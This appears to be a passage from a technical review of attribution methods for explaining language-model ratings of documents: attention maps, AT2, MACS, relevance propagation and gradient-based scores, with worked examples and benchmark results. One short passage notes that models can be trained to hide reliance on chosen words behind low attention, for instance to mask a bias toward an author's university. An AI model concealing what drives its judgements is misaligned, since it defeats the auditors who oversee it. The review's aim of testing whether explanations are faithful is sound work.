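| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original model's attention weights helped the simple model more than equal weights did on all four tasks, so they contained information about which words are useful for the task. This does not show that the original model relied on those words, because the simple model learned its own way of using them.

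The fourth test also confirmed part of Jain and Wallace's case. On film reviews, one of the models trained to attend differently had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, where the maximum possible difference is about 0.69. A whole model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with clearly different attention, although the difference in attention was smaller than when Jain and Wallace adjusted the weights for each text separately.

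Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on chosen words while still relying on them (summarised in Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*). A developer could in principle use the same approach to hide a model's reliance on the authors' university in sentence D.

### An explanation and the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". When A and B have identical value vectors, several maps would lead to the same rating, but that doesn't make the head's actual map false.

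A highlight on A doesn't show that the rating depended on A, because B can replace it, or that nothing else mattered. Someone who wants to know whether the university (D) influenced the rating needs evidence about D, and an explanation in terms of A doesn't provide it, even if it is reasonable.

Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but think a model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter think the standard should depend on what the explanation is for, though they agree that researchers looking for one true, faithful account should be cautious. I would set a stricter standard when a model appraises a document, because a teacher who sees one highlighted passage will probably take it as the reason for the grade.

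### What carries over to language models

Most of the models in this dispute were recurrent networks with one attention layer, so the numbers don't transfer directly to today's language models. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) finds that using equal attention weights instead of learned ones makes little difference to text classification. But Bastings and Filippova note that equal weights make a translation model much worse. Today's language models also need attention, because only their attention heads move content between positions.

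The problem of mixed content does carry over, because a language model mixes content in every layer.

A single attention map is also less likely to explain a prediction in a language model than in Jain and Wallace's classifiers. Everything that reached the output of those classifiers passed through one attention layer, whereas much of what reaches a language model's output bypasses any given head. If attention was an unreliable guide even in the classifiers, we need separate evidence that one head's map predicts anything about the rating.

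### The case for scoring the input directly

Most of the researchers in this dispute wanted to give a model's developers a faithful account of which input words mattered most to a prediction. Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute had overlooked a simpler question, which was why anyone should use attention for this when other methods already aim to do it. Those methods use gradients, pass the output value backwards through the network, or remove words and measure the effect.

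These methods generally follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step, after information from different words has mixed. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients themselves. Attention takes less computation, but a gradient needs only one extra backward pass through the network and often a single line of code.

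Their argument against using a raw attention map by default is strong, but it doesn't establish that any particular alternative is faithful, and they don't endorse one. They warn that removing words can produce unnatural text, that some scoring methods are unreliable, and that a list of word scores explains a complex model only in a narrow sense. They still consider attention worth studying for what it does inside a model.

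### Learning which heads to trust

The best current case for attention comes from methods that don't treat all heads alike. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, present AT2, which learns a coefficient for each head from removal experiments. A sentence's attribution score is

score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₙaₙ

where aₕ is the attention that head h gives the sentence, θₕ is the head's coefficient, and n is the number of heads.

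Suppose that one head gives C 0.20 of its attention and D 0.02, while another gives C 0.01 and D 0.60. A plain average ranks D higher, with 0.31 against 0.105 for C. If the method instead uses coefficients learned from removal experiments, 3 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, C scores 0.601 and D scores 0.12. Both calculations use the same attention weights, but the coefficients add information about which head's attention predicts a change in the output.

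To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 altered versions of each, in which every token had a 50% chance of being removed. They recorded how likely the model was to produce each sentence of its original response, then adjusted the coefficients to predict these results. This took about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, AT2 can score new texts without removing any tokens, in less than half the time of one run.

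The tests of AT2 used separate examples, mainly news summaries and answers to questions. One test removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how much less likely the response became. Another removed random sets of pieces and checked whether the scores predicted the ranking of their effects. AT2 did about as well as a method that needs many new removals for every text, and better than gradients or the plain average of all attention heads, which did especially poorly for the model Phi-3.5-mini. The evidence for AT2 comes from calibrating attention against removals and then testing it on new ones, so it doesn't extend to the raw attention map.

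AT2 adds up separate scores, so it can't represent the overlap between A and B. If removing either one alone changes nothing but removing both lowers the rating by 0.8, a fair additive score for each is 0.4. These scores correctly predict the joint effect but wrongly predict that removing A alone would lower the rating by 0.4.

Ratings raise another difficulty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" will probably attend to words relevant to both. The attention weights just before a rating are likewise the same whichever rating token follows, so AT2 would give C the same score for "2" as for "4", although removing the dropouts would probably make "2" less likely and "4" more likely. One could instead train the coefficients on changes in the expected rating, but if one head attended to both merits and faults, its coefficient would still push the scores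 of both in the same direction.

The choice of calibration examples matters too. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a similar method for images, which uses the attention of 1,152 heads to predict the effect of removing a region. Its calibration examples come only from cases where the model answered correctly. An audit of grades would also need examples of wrong verdicts, because those most need explaining.

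### Fixed formulas and selected heads

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed formula called MACS, which is not calibrated on removals. For each input token, MACS takes the largest attention weight from any head in each layer, raises very small values to a minimum, and multiplies the results across all layers. A token scores highly only if some head attends to it strongly in most layers.

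Researchers tested MACS on 350 questions about short passages, using Llama 3.1 8B. They hid up to 20 per cent of the tokens, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring, and compared how well the model still answered. The difference between the two orders was 0.315 for MACS, 0.323 for a form of relevance propagation, 0.082 for attention rollout and about zero for random scores. This is good evidence that MACS finds tokens the answers depend on. But the task was to retrieve a fact from a passage, and a grade may depend on many passages.

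In *MULTATTNATTRIB*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) selected eight of a model's 1,536 attention heads instead of combining them all. To choose them, they ran the model on 90 labelled examples, then replaced the evidence in each with material of the same size from another document. A head scored well if its attention to that place fell after the replacement, which suggests that it responded to the content rather than the position.

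On new questions, these heads pointed to the labelled evidence with an F1 score of 0.596 for text and 0.776 for images. Selecting heads by how much they attended to the evidence gave 0.595 and 0.712, so the replacement experiments helped with images but not with text. A method that asks a model to cite its sources reached 0.764 on text.

These scores, like Saha and Mitra's comparison with human markings, don't show whether the passages produced the answer. The method works even on answers the model didn't write, such as the human annotators' answers used in one of the tests.

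### A legal model built around sentence attention

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that uses attention to predict which laws apply to a court case. The model turns each sentence of the case description into a list of numbers. For each law, attention heads compare the law's text with every sentence and form a weighted average of these lists. The model uses the result to decide whether the law applies. The sentence with the largest weight in each head serves as the explanation. For an Indian law on theft from buildings, one such sentence reported that a room was open and the machinery in it was missing.

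Pawar and colleagues knew of the 2019 dispute, so they did not rely on the attention weights alone. They also deleted the most attended sentences and checked how the model's predictions changed, and they concluded that the explanations were useful. This is the right kind of check because it tests whether the predictions depend on the highlighted sentences.

The design also makes the weights easier to interpret, because the model processes each sentence separately and a weight on a sentence therefore refers only to that sentence's content. The model resembles the simple networks in which Jain and Wallace found much better agreement between attention and gradients. A language model that reads the whole case at once mixes content from different sentences, so the same check would have to be repeated for it.

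### Whether highlights help people

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether highlights help people judge when to rely on a model. They randomly assigned 180 people to nine groups. Every group saw a model's predictions of the bird species in photographs. Five groups also saw maps of the important parts of each image, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation. The participants then predicted which images the model would get right or wrong.

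People who saw the maps did not predict this significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Explanations that named concepts that influenced the prediction, such as stripes, did help, as did explanations that showed what would have to change in the image for the model to give a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on average, and that of the other two kinds of explanation between 6.1 and 7.4.

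The five maps came from methods that score parts of an image, including gradients and relevance propagation. Despite the paper's title, none showed a language model's attention weights. The study is therefore better evidence about highlights in general than about attention, and it concerns birds rather than documents. It also complicates Bastings and Filippova's proposal to replace attention with a method designed to score inputs. Such a method may give developers a more faithful map, but a teacher or reviewer may still be unable to tell from the map when the model is wrong.

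## How relevance propagation works and where it breaks

Bastings and Filippova pointed to relevance propagation as one alternative to attention weights. It starts from a number at the model's output, such as the logit of the rating "3", and divides it among the inputs of the last layer. It then divides each share among the inputs of the layer below, and continues down to the tokens of the document. Each token gets a positive or negative attribution score, called its relevance.

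Bach and colleagues introduced relevance propagation in 2015. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces its spread from image classifiers to recurrent networks and then to language models. Unlike an attention map, relevance propagation covers the feed-forward blocks as well as the attention heads, and its scores can show that a passage lowered the output.

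### Dividing a number among its inputs

The method's main principle is conservation, which means that the relevances in every layer should add up to the number at the output. For a document of n tokens and an output f,

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f

where Rᵢ is the relevance of token i. If the logit of "3" is 12 and the tokens of sentence A have a total relevance of 3, A accounts for a quarter of the logit.

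Much of a language model consists of linear layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Multiplying an input by its weight gives its contribution, zᵢ. The epsilon rule divides the output's relevance R in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = R · zᵢ / (z + ε · sign(z))

Here z is the sum of the contributions, sign(z) is 1 or −1 to match the sign of z, and ε is a small positive number called the stabiliser. The relevance of an input that feeds several outputs is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

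Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and the output's relevance is also 2. With ε set to zero, the inputs receive relevance scores of 3 and −1. If the whole network consisted of such layers, these scores would equal the leave-one-out effects, because setting the first input to zero would lower the output by 3.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 give an output of only 0.1, which may still have a relevance of 1 if later layers depend on it heavily. Without the stabiliser, the inputs would receive relevances of 30 and −29. With ε at 0.1, the rule divides by 0.2 instead of 0.1, and they receive 15 and −14.5. The total is then 0.5 because the stabiliser has absorbed half of the relevance.

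*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies the method to models that process images and text, gives the same reason for adding a stabiliser. In practice the stabiliser is often much smaller than 0.1, and *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) sets it to one millionth. A value that small absorbs almost no relevance, but it also leaves the 30 and −29 nearly unchanged. Two passages with very large scores of opposite sign may therefore have had little combined effect.

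Linear layers often add a constant to the weighted sum, and the constant also receives a share of the relevance. Arras and colleagues note that the token scores add up exactly to the logit only if all these constants are zero.

Conservation also allows many ways to divide the relevance among the inputs. Relevances of 1 and 1 add up to 2, as do 3 and −1. Researchers who work on images often use the gamma rule, which enlarges positive contributions before dividing the relevance. With gamma set to 0.25, it gives the same two inputs 2.73 and −0.73. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, used the rule to reduce noise in image models but left it out for language models, whose maps had no visible noise. A correct total is a useful check on the software, but it doesn't show that the right tokens received the relevance.

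### Normalisation

Between its other steps, a language model rescales its states to keep their numbers within a similar range. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) found that this rescaling destroys nearly all the relevance under gradient times input, a simpler method that multiplies each input by its gradient.

The relevance disappears because normalisation undoes any change of scale. Doubling every input leaves the output almost the same, so the inputs' relevance scores add up to almost zero. Ali and colleagues derived the exact loss. In a typical case, only about one millionth of the relevance remains after one normalisation step.

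The remedy is to treat the number that the model divides by as a constant. The step is then linear, so relevance passes through it. Treating the number as a constant also makes the method easy to program. One runs the model as usual, has the software treat certain factors as constants, and computes gradient times input.

Errors at this step are hard to see on a map. Nishankar and colleagues tried existing rules on five image models with layers that had no published rule. The relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several-fold. The maps still had their highest values on the right objects, because a map that adds up to zero still has a maximum. A program that overlooks one normalisation layer can produce the same fault without an error message, so anyone who uses relevance maps on essays or trial reports should also check the relevance totals.

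### Two ways through an attention head

In an attention head, both the weights and the value vectors depend on the text. If a head reads the single number 1 from one position and 6 from another, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, as they do the divisor in normalisation. Later papers call this variant CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. The two values receive relevance of 0.8 and 1.2, and the weights receive none. Norm-based analysis would also rank the second position higher despite its smaller weight, but CP-LRP keeps the sign of each contribution and traces it further down the network.

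Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP assigns no relevance to whatever determines where the head attends. Suppose the instructions to the model mention random allocation, and this changes the query at the last position so that the head attends to sentence A. The instructions influenced the rating by directing attention, but CP-LRP assigns them no relevance for this influence.

Their own variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. In the example, the weights receive 0.4 and 0.6, and so do the values. The weights' share then has to pass through the softmax that produced them, for which AttnLRP uses this rule:

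R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · [R(αᵢ) − αᵢ · T]

Here sᵢ is the head's score for position i, αᵢ is the resulting attention weight, and T is the total relevance of all the weights. Suppose the scores are 1.386 and 0, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. T is 1, so the first score receives a relevance of 1.386 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.55 and the second receives 0. The first score's relevance is negative because the value at that position, 1, is below the head's output of 2, so more attention to that position would lower the output. AttnLRP then splits each score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

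The weights had a total relevance of 1, but the scores have a total of −0.55, so the softmax step does not conserve relevance among its inputs. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax produces equal weights even when every score is zero. It behaves as though it contained a constant, and they assign the missing relevance to that constant. This is reasonable, but the relevance scores shown on the document no longer add up to the logit. In an image model, Nishankar and colleagues found that AttnLRP's softmax step retained 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% when they held the attention weights fixed, although AttnLRP's maps located objects better.

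Rules that force conservation through the softmax can do much worse. Achtibat and colleagues tried two of them on a question about how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922. Relevance values reached about ±10¹⁵, and the maps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP gave the correct token the most relevance, while CP-LRP gave a lot of relevance to the opening token, the usual attention sink.

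### Choosing the number to explain

A relevance map explains one number, but a model's rating depends on several logits. A map that starts from the logit of "3" alone would include anything that raised all five rating logits equally. Arras and colleagues start from the difference between two logits, which removes these shared effects.

For the study rated 3.2, propagation could start from the logit of "3" minus the logit of "4". If the model counted the dropouts against the study, sentence C would have a positive score, because it raised the logit of "3" relative to that of "4". Sentence A would probably have a negative score. Starting from "3" minus "2" could reverse both signs. A reader who doesn't know which ratings a map compares can't tell whether a green sentence helped or harmed the study.

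Propagating relevance from the expected rating, which seems the natural choice, means passing it back through the softmax that turns logits into probabilities. Achtibat and colleagues warn that relevance can vanish there when the model is almost certain of one token. In Thelwall and Yang's example, the model was almost certain of "3", so small changes to the logits would hardly move the expected rating. The relevance map would be nearly blank even though the article must have influenced the verdict.

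### Cost and access

Relevance propagation needs one forward run of the model and about one backward pass, however many tokens the document has. Removing tokens one at a time needs a separate run for each, so a document of 2,000 tokens needs about 2,000 runs. The backward pass takes more memory because it uses values from the forward run. Achtibat and colleagues describe how to store fewer of these values by doing a second forward run. Arras and colleagues later made AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast by treating suitable factors as constants instead of computing the relevances explicitly at each layer.

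As with attention maps, outsiders can't apply the method to ChatGPT. The documentation of LXT, the software for AttnLRP, also describes relevance propagation as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific purposes, so an exam board that wanted to use it would have to look into a licence.

### Tests that restore or remove words

Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP by starting from a blank text, restoring words in order of relevance and recording how quickly the model's confidence in the correct class recovered. On single sentences from film reviews, the average confidence was 0.908 with CP-LRP, 0.847 with gradient times input, 0.713 with attention rollout and 0.664 with a random order. Almost all of the improvement over gradient times input came from the repair to normalisation, which reached 0.907 by itself. Holding the attention weights constant without that repair gave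 0.855.

Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for words that influenced a sentiment classifier but should not have. Among the names in the reviews, "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the output most strongly towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed it towards negative. An auditor could look for the influence of a university (sentence D) in the same way. Ali and colleagues prefer this method to inserting names into standard sentences, which may produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. However, the names they compared came from different reviews, and only swapping names within the same review would show that the name itself changed the verdict.

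Achtibat and colleagues compared the two variants and attention rollout on Llama 2 7B by removing words, either the most relevant first or the least relevant first. A larger gap between the two resulting curves means a better ranking of the words. On film reviews, the gap was 2.50 for AttnLRP, 1.72 for CP-LRP and −0.64 for attention rollout. On Wikipedia articles, the gaps were 10.93, 7.85 and −3.49.

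The variants sometimes give similar results. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies AttnLRP and the fixed-weight rule to models of gene activity in cells. AttnLRP scored higher in two of three comparisons and lower in the third, and both rules scored far higher than attention rollout. In another model, switching between the rules barely changed the ranking of genes.

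### Sentences with a known answer

Arras and colleagues wanted a test in which the relevant word was known in advance, so they used about 29,000 examples in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, "keys" should decide the verb form. They computed relevance from the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and checked whether a token of the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance.

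They also tested ALTI-Logit, which adds up the contributions of the attention heads and feed-forward blocks to the logit. Like CP-LRP, it holds the attention weights fixed, but it does not trace the output of the feed-forward blocks back to earlier tokens. The table gives the percentage of examples in which each method ranked the subject among the top two tokens.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
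|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Fixed attention weights, as in CP-LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP clearly performed best on the Llama models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both methods that hold the attention weights fixed. The models have similar components, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. A good result on one family of models is therefore not enough to justify using a method on another.

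The figures also look better than the maps would. On the smaller Llama model, only 38.7 per cent of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject, so most of the colour was on other words. Some of those words may have mattered too. In "each of the keys is", for instance, the subject is "each", but a model could have learned something from "of the".

The known answers came from a program that analyses grammar and sometimes makes mistakes. Arras and colleagues found a more serious fault in an earlier version of the test, which took the first subject in the sentence as the answer even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting this raised one score for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81. They also evaluated only examples in which the model had chosen the right verb form. When a model grades a document, nobody knows in advance which sentence should have the most relevance.

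### Relevance of internal components

Relevance propagation also assigns scores to the components inside a model, and researchers can check these scores by changing the components directly. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared relevance propagation with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures the change in the model's answer. The comparison used 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives another an object, and the model had to name the recipient.

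One study estimated each component's effect by combining the change in its output with coefficients from relevance propagation, with the attention weights held fixed. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, these estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for estimates from ordinary gradients. This is strong evidence that relevance propagation's rules remove a source of error in gradients. However, the prompts came from only three sentence templates, and the estimates concern blocks of the network rather than passages in a long document.

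### Same function, different relevance

Implementation invariance requires an explanation method to give the same scores to two programs that compute the same function in different steps. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products violates this requirement.

Their example is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives half of the 24 to the number 4 and half to the product of 2 and 3, then splits that second half equally between 2 and 3. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore receive 6, 6 and 12. If the program multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. In either program, setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24.

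The leave-one-out effects are consistent, but they add up to 72, so they can't serve as shares of the output. Dividing the 24 equally among all three factors in one step would give each 8. Achtibat et al. prove that this equal division matches the Shapley values when a missing factor counts as zero. The inconsistency arises because the program applies the rule twice, to two factors at a time. You et al. suggest that future methods treat larger parts of an attention head as a single step, but they did not build such a method.

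To see how much the order of multiplication matters in a trained model, they made two small attention models without a softmax. The models had the same weights and gave the same answers about handwritten digits, but multiplied the queries, keys and values in a different order. The correlation between AttnLRP's maps for the two models was 0.79. The maps' correlation with leave-one-out effects was close to zero for both models, at 0.07 and −0.07.

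Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between a blank input and the real one, gave identical maps for the two models, but its correlation with the leave-one-out effects was −0.37. A method can therefore satisfy implementation invariance and still disagree with the effect of removing part of the input. In an ordinary language model, the softmax prevents this regrouping, so the 0.79 doesn't carry over directly.

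### Agreement with leave-one-out effects

You et al. then tested the softmax rule on versions of BERT that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and calculated how well each method's scores correlated with these leave-one-out effects. They also measured the deletion gap, a comparison between removal orders like the one Achtibat et al. used.

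| Method | Short reviews: correlation | Short reviews: deletion gap | Long reviews: correlation | Long reviews: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On short reviews, leaving out the softmax step more than doubled the correlation. You et al. attribute this to the softmax rule, which approximates the function by its slope at the current scores. The slope describes small changes, but removing a word is a large change. When several scores are high and close together, the slope may be a poor guide to the effect of removing one. On long reviews, the two variants were practically equal, possibly because longer texts contain more words that overlap in meaning.

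Leave-one-out effects, shown in the last row of the table, had a smaller deletion gap than either form of relevance propagation, and on long reviews the gap was less than half as large. Removing words one at a time is evidently a poor way to predict the effect of removing many together.

If two sentences in a document can replace each other, removing either one alone barely changes the model's judgement, so both have a leave-one-out effect near zero. Relevance propagation could correctly give each of them a substantial score, which would lower its correlation with leave-one-out effects. A low correlation is therefore strong evidence against a map only if the map is supposed to predict the effect of removing one passage by itself.

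You and colleagues also held the attention weights fixed in some of BERT's 12 layers while keeping AttnLRP's softmax rule in the others. On short reviews, fixing the weights in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while fixing them in the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The results on long reviews fit this conclusion less well, because fixing the weights in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while fixing them in the first seven raised it to 0.30.

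The same experiment shows that AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over the other method in deletion gap on short reviews means little. With the weights fixed in all layers, the gap was 0.79. Keeping AttnLRP's rule in only the first layer raised it to 0.98, an increase almost five times as large as that lead.

BERT is a small, old model, and the other network in the study was smaller still. Masking a token can also leave a text unlike those the model learned from. Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict with Arras and colleagues, who found AttnLRP better on both Llama and BERT base, the model that You and colleagues adapted for reviews. The tasks and the standards of comparison must account for at least part of the disagreement. Someone who wants to explain grades can't just adopt the variant that did better in either study, and would have to compare the variants on the model and the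 kind of document in question.

### Relevance carried by word position

Models need information about word order, because "the treatment failed after the trial ended" and "the trial ended after the treatment failed" contain the same words. Some models, including BERT and GPT-2, add a position vector to each word's vector at the start. Llama uses rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position.

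Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues argue in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier forms of relevance propagation lose the relevance that belongs to position. Suppose one number in a state is 2, of which 1.5 comes from the word and 0.5 from its position. If that number's relevance is also 2, the epsilon rule assigns 1.5 to the word and 0.5 to the position. A map that records only the words omits the 0.5, so its scores no longer add up to the output.

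Their remedy treats a token's position as a separate input. For rotary encoding, they do this at every layer, and the position receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This split requires queries and keys to receive relevance, so the remedy can extend AttnLRP but not CP-LRP. A token's final score is the sum of its word relevance and its position relevance from all layers.

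Bakish and colleagues tested the result by restoring words in order of relevance. On film reviews, the score for Llama 2 7B rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796, and a measure of error in the output fell by 14.5 per cent. With Llama 3 8B, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions, but only from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. Position relevance alone scored 0.771 on the film reviews, almost as good as AttnLRP, and 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, better than AttnLRP.

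These gains may not all come from position, because Bakish and colleagues also discard every negative part of the relevance before adding it up. When they left out this step and the separate treatment of layers, the score on film reviews dropped to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Removing the negative parts from AttnLRP's scores would help show how much of the improvement comes from position.

When negative relevance is discarded, the map can no longer show that sentence C lowered the document's rating. Adding word relevance and position relevance together also hides which one mattered. A high score for C could mean that the model lowered the rating because of the dropouts, or that it gave extra weight to whatever was in the third sentence. Displaying the two kinds of relevance separately would help, and moving C elsewhere in the document would test the effect of position directly.

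### Extending the method to other architectures

Most software for relevance propagation has a rule for each type of layer, so a new model design needs new code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) report in *Always Keep Your Promises* that LXT supports particular versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT and GPT-2, along with image transformers. Their system, DynamicLRP, instead has rules for the basic operations that make up these layers, such as addition and multiplication.

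Software for computing gradients does not store the inputs to an addition, because the gradient doesn't depend on them, but relevance propagation needs them to calculate how much each one contributed. DynamicLRP postpones dividing the relevance among the inputs, continues through the network until it can recover the missing values, and then completes the step.

The system had rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models. The models included the speech recogniser Whisper and a version of Mamba, a language model that updates a running summary of the text instead of using attention. An attention map can't cover Mamba's design, or most of Kimi K3's layers. Relevance propagation can cover Mamba's design as long as it has a rule for every operation.

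But a rule for every operation doesn't make the scores faithful. For text, Lee and Millan Arias tested the scores on two question-answering models with 335 and 780 million parameters. The token with the highest relevance was inside the model's answer in 97.5 and 98.6 per cent of cases. For Mamba, they checked only that the rules covered its operations. The question-answering task, like the one used to test MACS, only required the model to retrieve a fact from a passage.

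The choice of rule for addition could matter a great deal in an appraisal. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to each input's size, ignoring its sign. Inputs of 3 and −1 with a relevance of 2 would then receive 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the epsilon rule gives them 3 and −1. Both rules conserve relevance, but Lee and Millan Arias's turns a negative contribution into a positive one. Every attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to the residual stream, so a map based on their rule could show the dropouts in sentence C as counting in the study's favour.

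## Attribution by gradients and by removing text

Relevance propagation needs a rule for every operation in the network. The software that trains models already computes gradients, and removing text requires only the ability to run the model again. Gradients and text removal can give different results for the same sentence.

### Gradient times input

A model represents each input token as a list of numbers called its embedding. The gradient of an output f is a list of the same length, which gives the rate at which f changes as each number in the embedding increases. Gradient times input is the dot product of the two:

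score = g · e

where g is the gradient and e is the embedding. If e is (2, −1) and g is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

The formula treats the model as a straight line around the current text. For a small change Δ in the embedding,

f(e + Δ) ≈ f(e) + g · Δ

If Δ is −e, the embedding becomes a list of zeros and the predicted drop in the output is g · e. The score therefore estimates the effect of blanking out the token. But this is not a small change, and the slope may not stay the same between the current embedding and zero.

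Suppose a study reports random allocation in one sentence, and let x be the strength of that sentence, from 0 (absent) to 1 (as written). The sentence adds 2.5x to the rating, up to a maximum of 1.0. At x = 1 the curve is flat, so the gradient and the score are both zero, yet deleting the sentence would lower the rating by 1.0. The score can also be too large. If the sentence added x¹⁰ instead, the gradient at x = 1 would be 10, and the score would be ten times the effect of deletion.

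### Gradients of a judge's verdict

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient times input to a judge model's output. The judge reads a question, an answer and one criterion, and outputs "True" or "False" to show whether the answer meets the criterion. The method computes the gradient of the output token's log-probability with respect to every token in the answer, in one backward pass. A softmax turns the resulting gradient-times-input scores into shares, and each token receives its share of the reward for meeting the criterion. These rewards are then used to train a model to write better answers.

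With Qwen2.5-1.5B as both writer and judge, training with gradient times input raised the model's score on a set of medical questions from 32.2 to 44.5. Training with a single reward for the whole answer reached 39.5, and using only the size of each gradient reached 38.7 or 38.0, depending on how size was measured. On academic questions, one of those size measures did slightly better than gradient times input, scoring 55.6 against 55.0.

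These gains suggest that the scores contain useful information about the answers. The gains are weaker evidence about what determined the verdict, which one could test by deleting the highest-scoring words and rerunning the judge.

The shares would also mislead as highlights on a graded essay. A softmax at temperature 1 turns scores of 1, 0 and −1 into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so a word that pushed the judge towards "False" still receives credit for "True". The raw scores keep their signs but, like relevance passed back through a softmax, they shrink when the judge is nearly certain. If "True" and "False" are the only options, the gradient of the log-probability of "True" is 500 times smaller at 99.9 per cent confidence than at 50 per cent, for the same gradient of the difference between the two logits. Computing the scores from that difference avoids the shrinkage.

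### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline input b to the actual input x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here i stands for one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text. In the example where the gain stops at 1.0, the slope is 2.5 for the first 40 per cent of the path and zero after that. The average slope is 1.0, which matches the effect of deleting the sentence. The scores for the whole input add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a limited number of points, often about 20.

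The baseline determines what the scores explain. Any part of the input that is identical in the baseline scores zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. If the baseline were another trial report with the same sentence D in the same place, D would score zero however much the university had raised the rating. A baseline of zeros avoids this problem, but neither it nor the mixtures along the path correspond to any text, so the average includes slopes at points unlike any input the model was trained on.

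Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, compared integrated gradients with gradient times input on six language models with one to four billion parameters. They blanked out the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and measured how much less likely the correct next token became. Integrated gradients did clearly worse in six of twelve comparisons and clearly better in one. In the other five, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. Averaging over a path fixes the flat curve in the example, but it doesn't reliably improve the ranking of tokens in real models.

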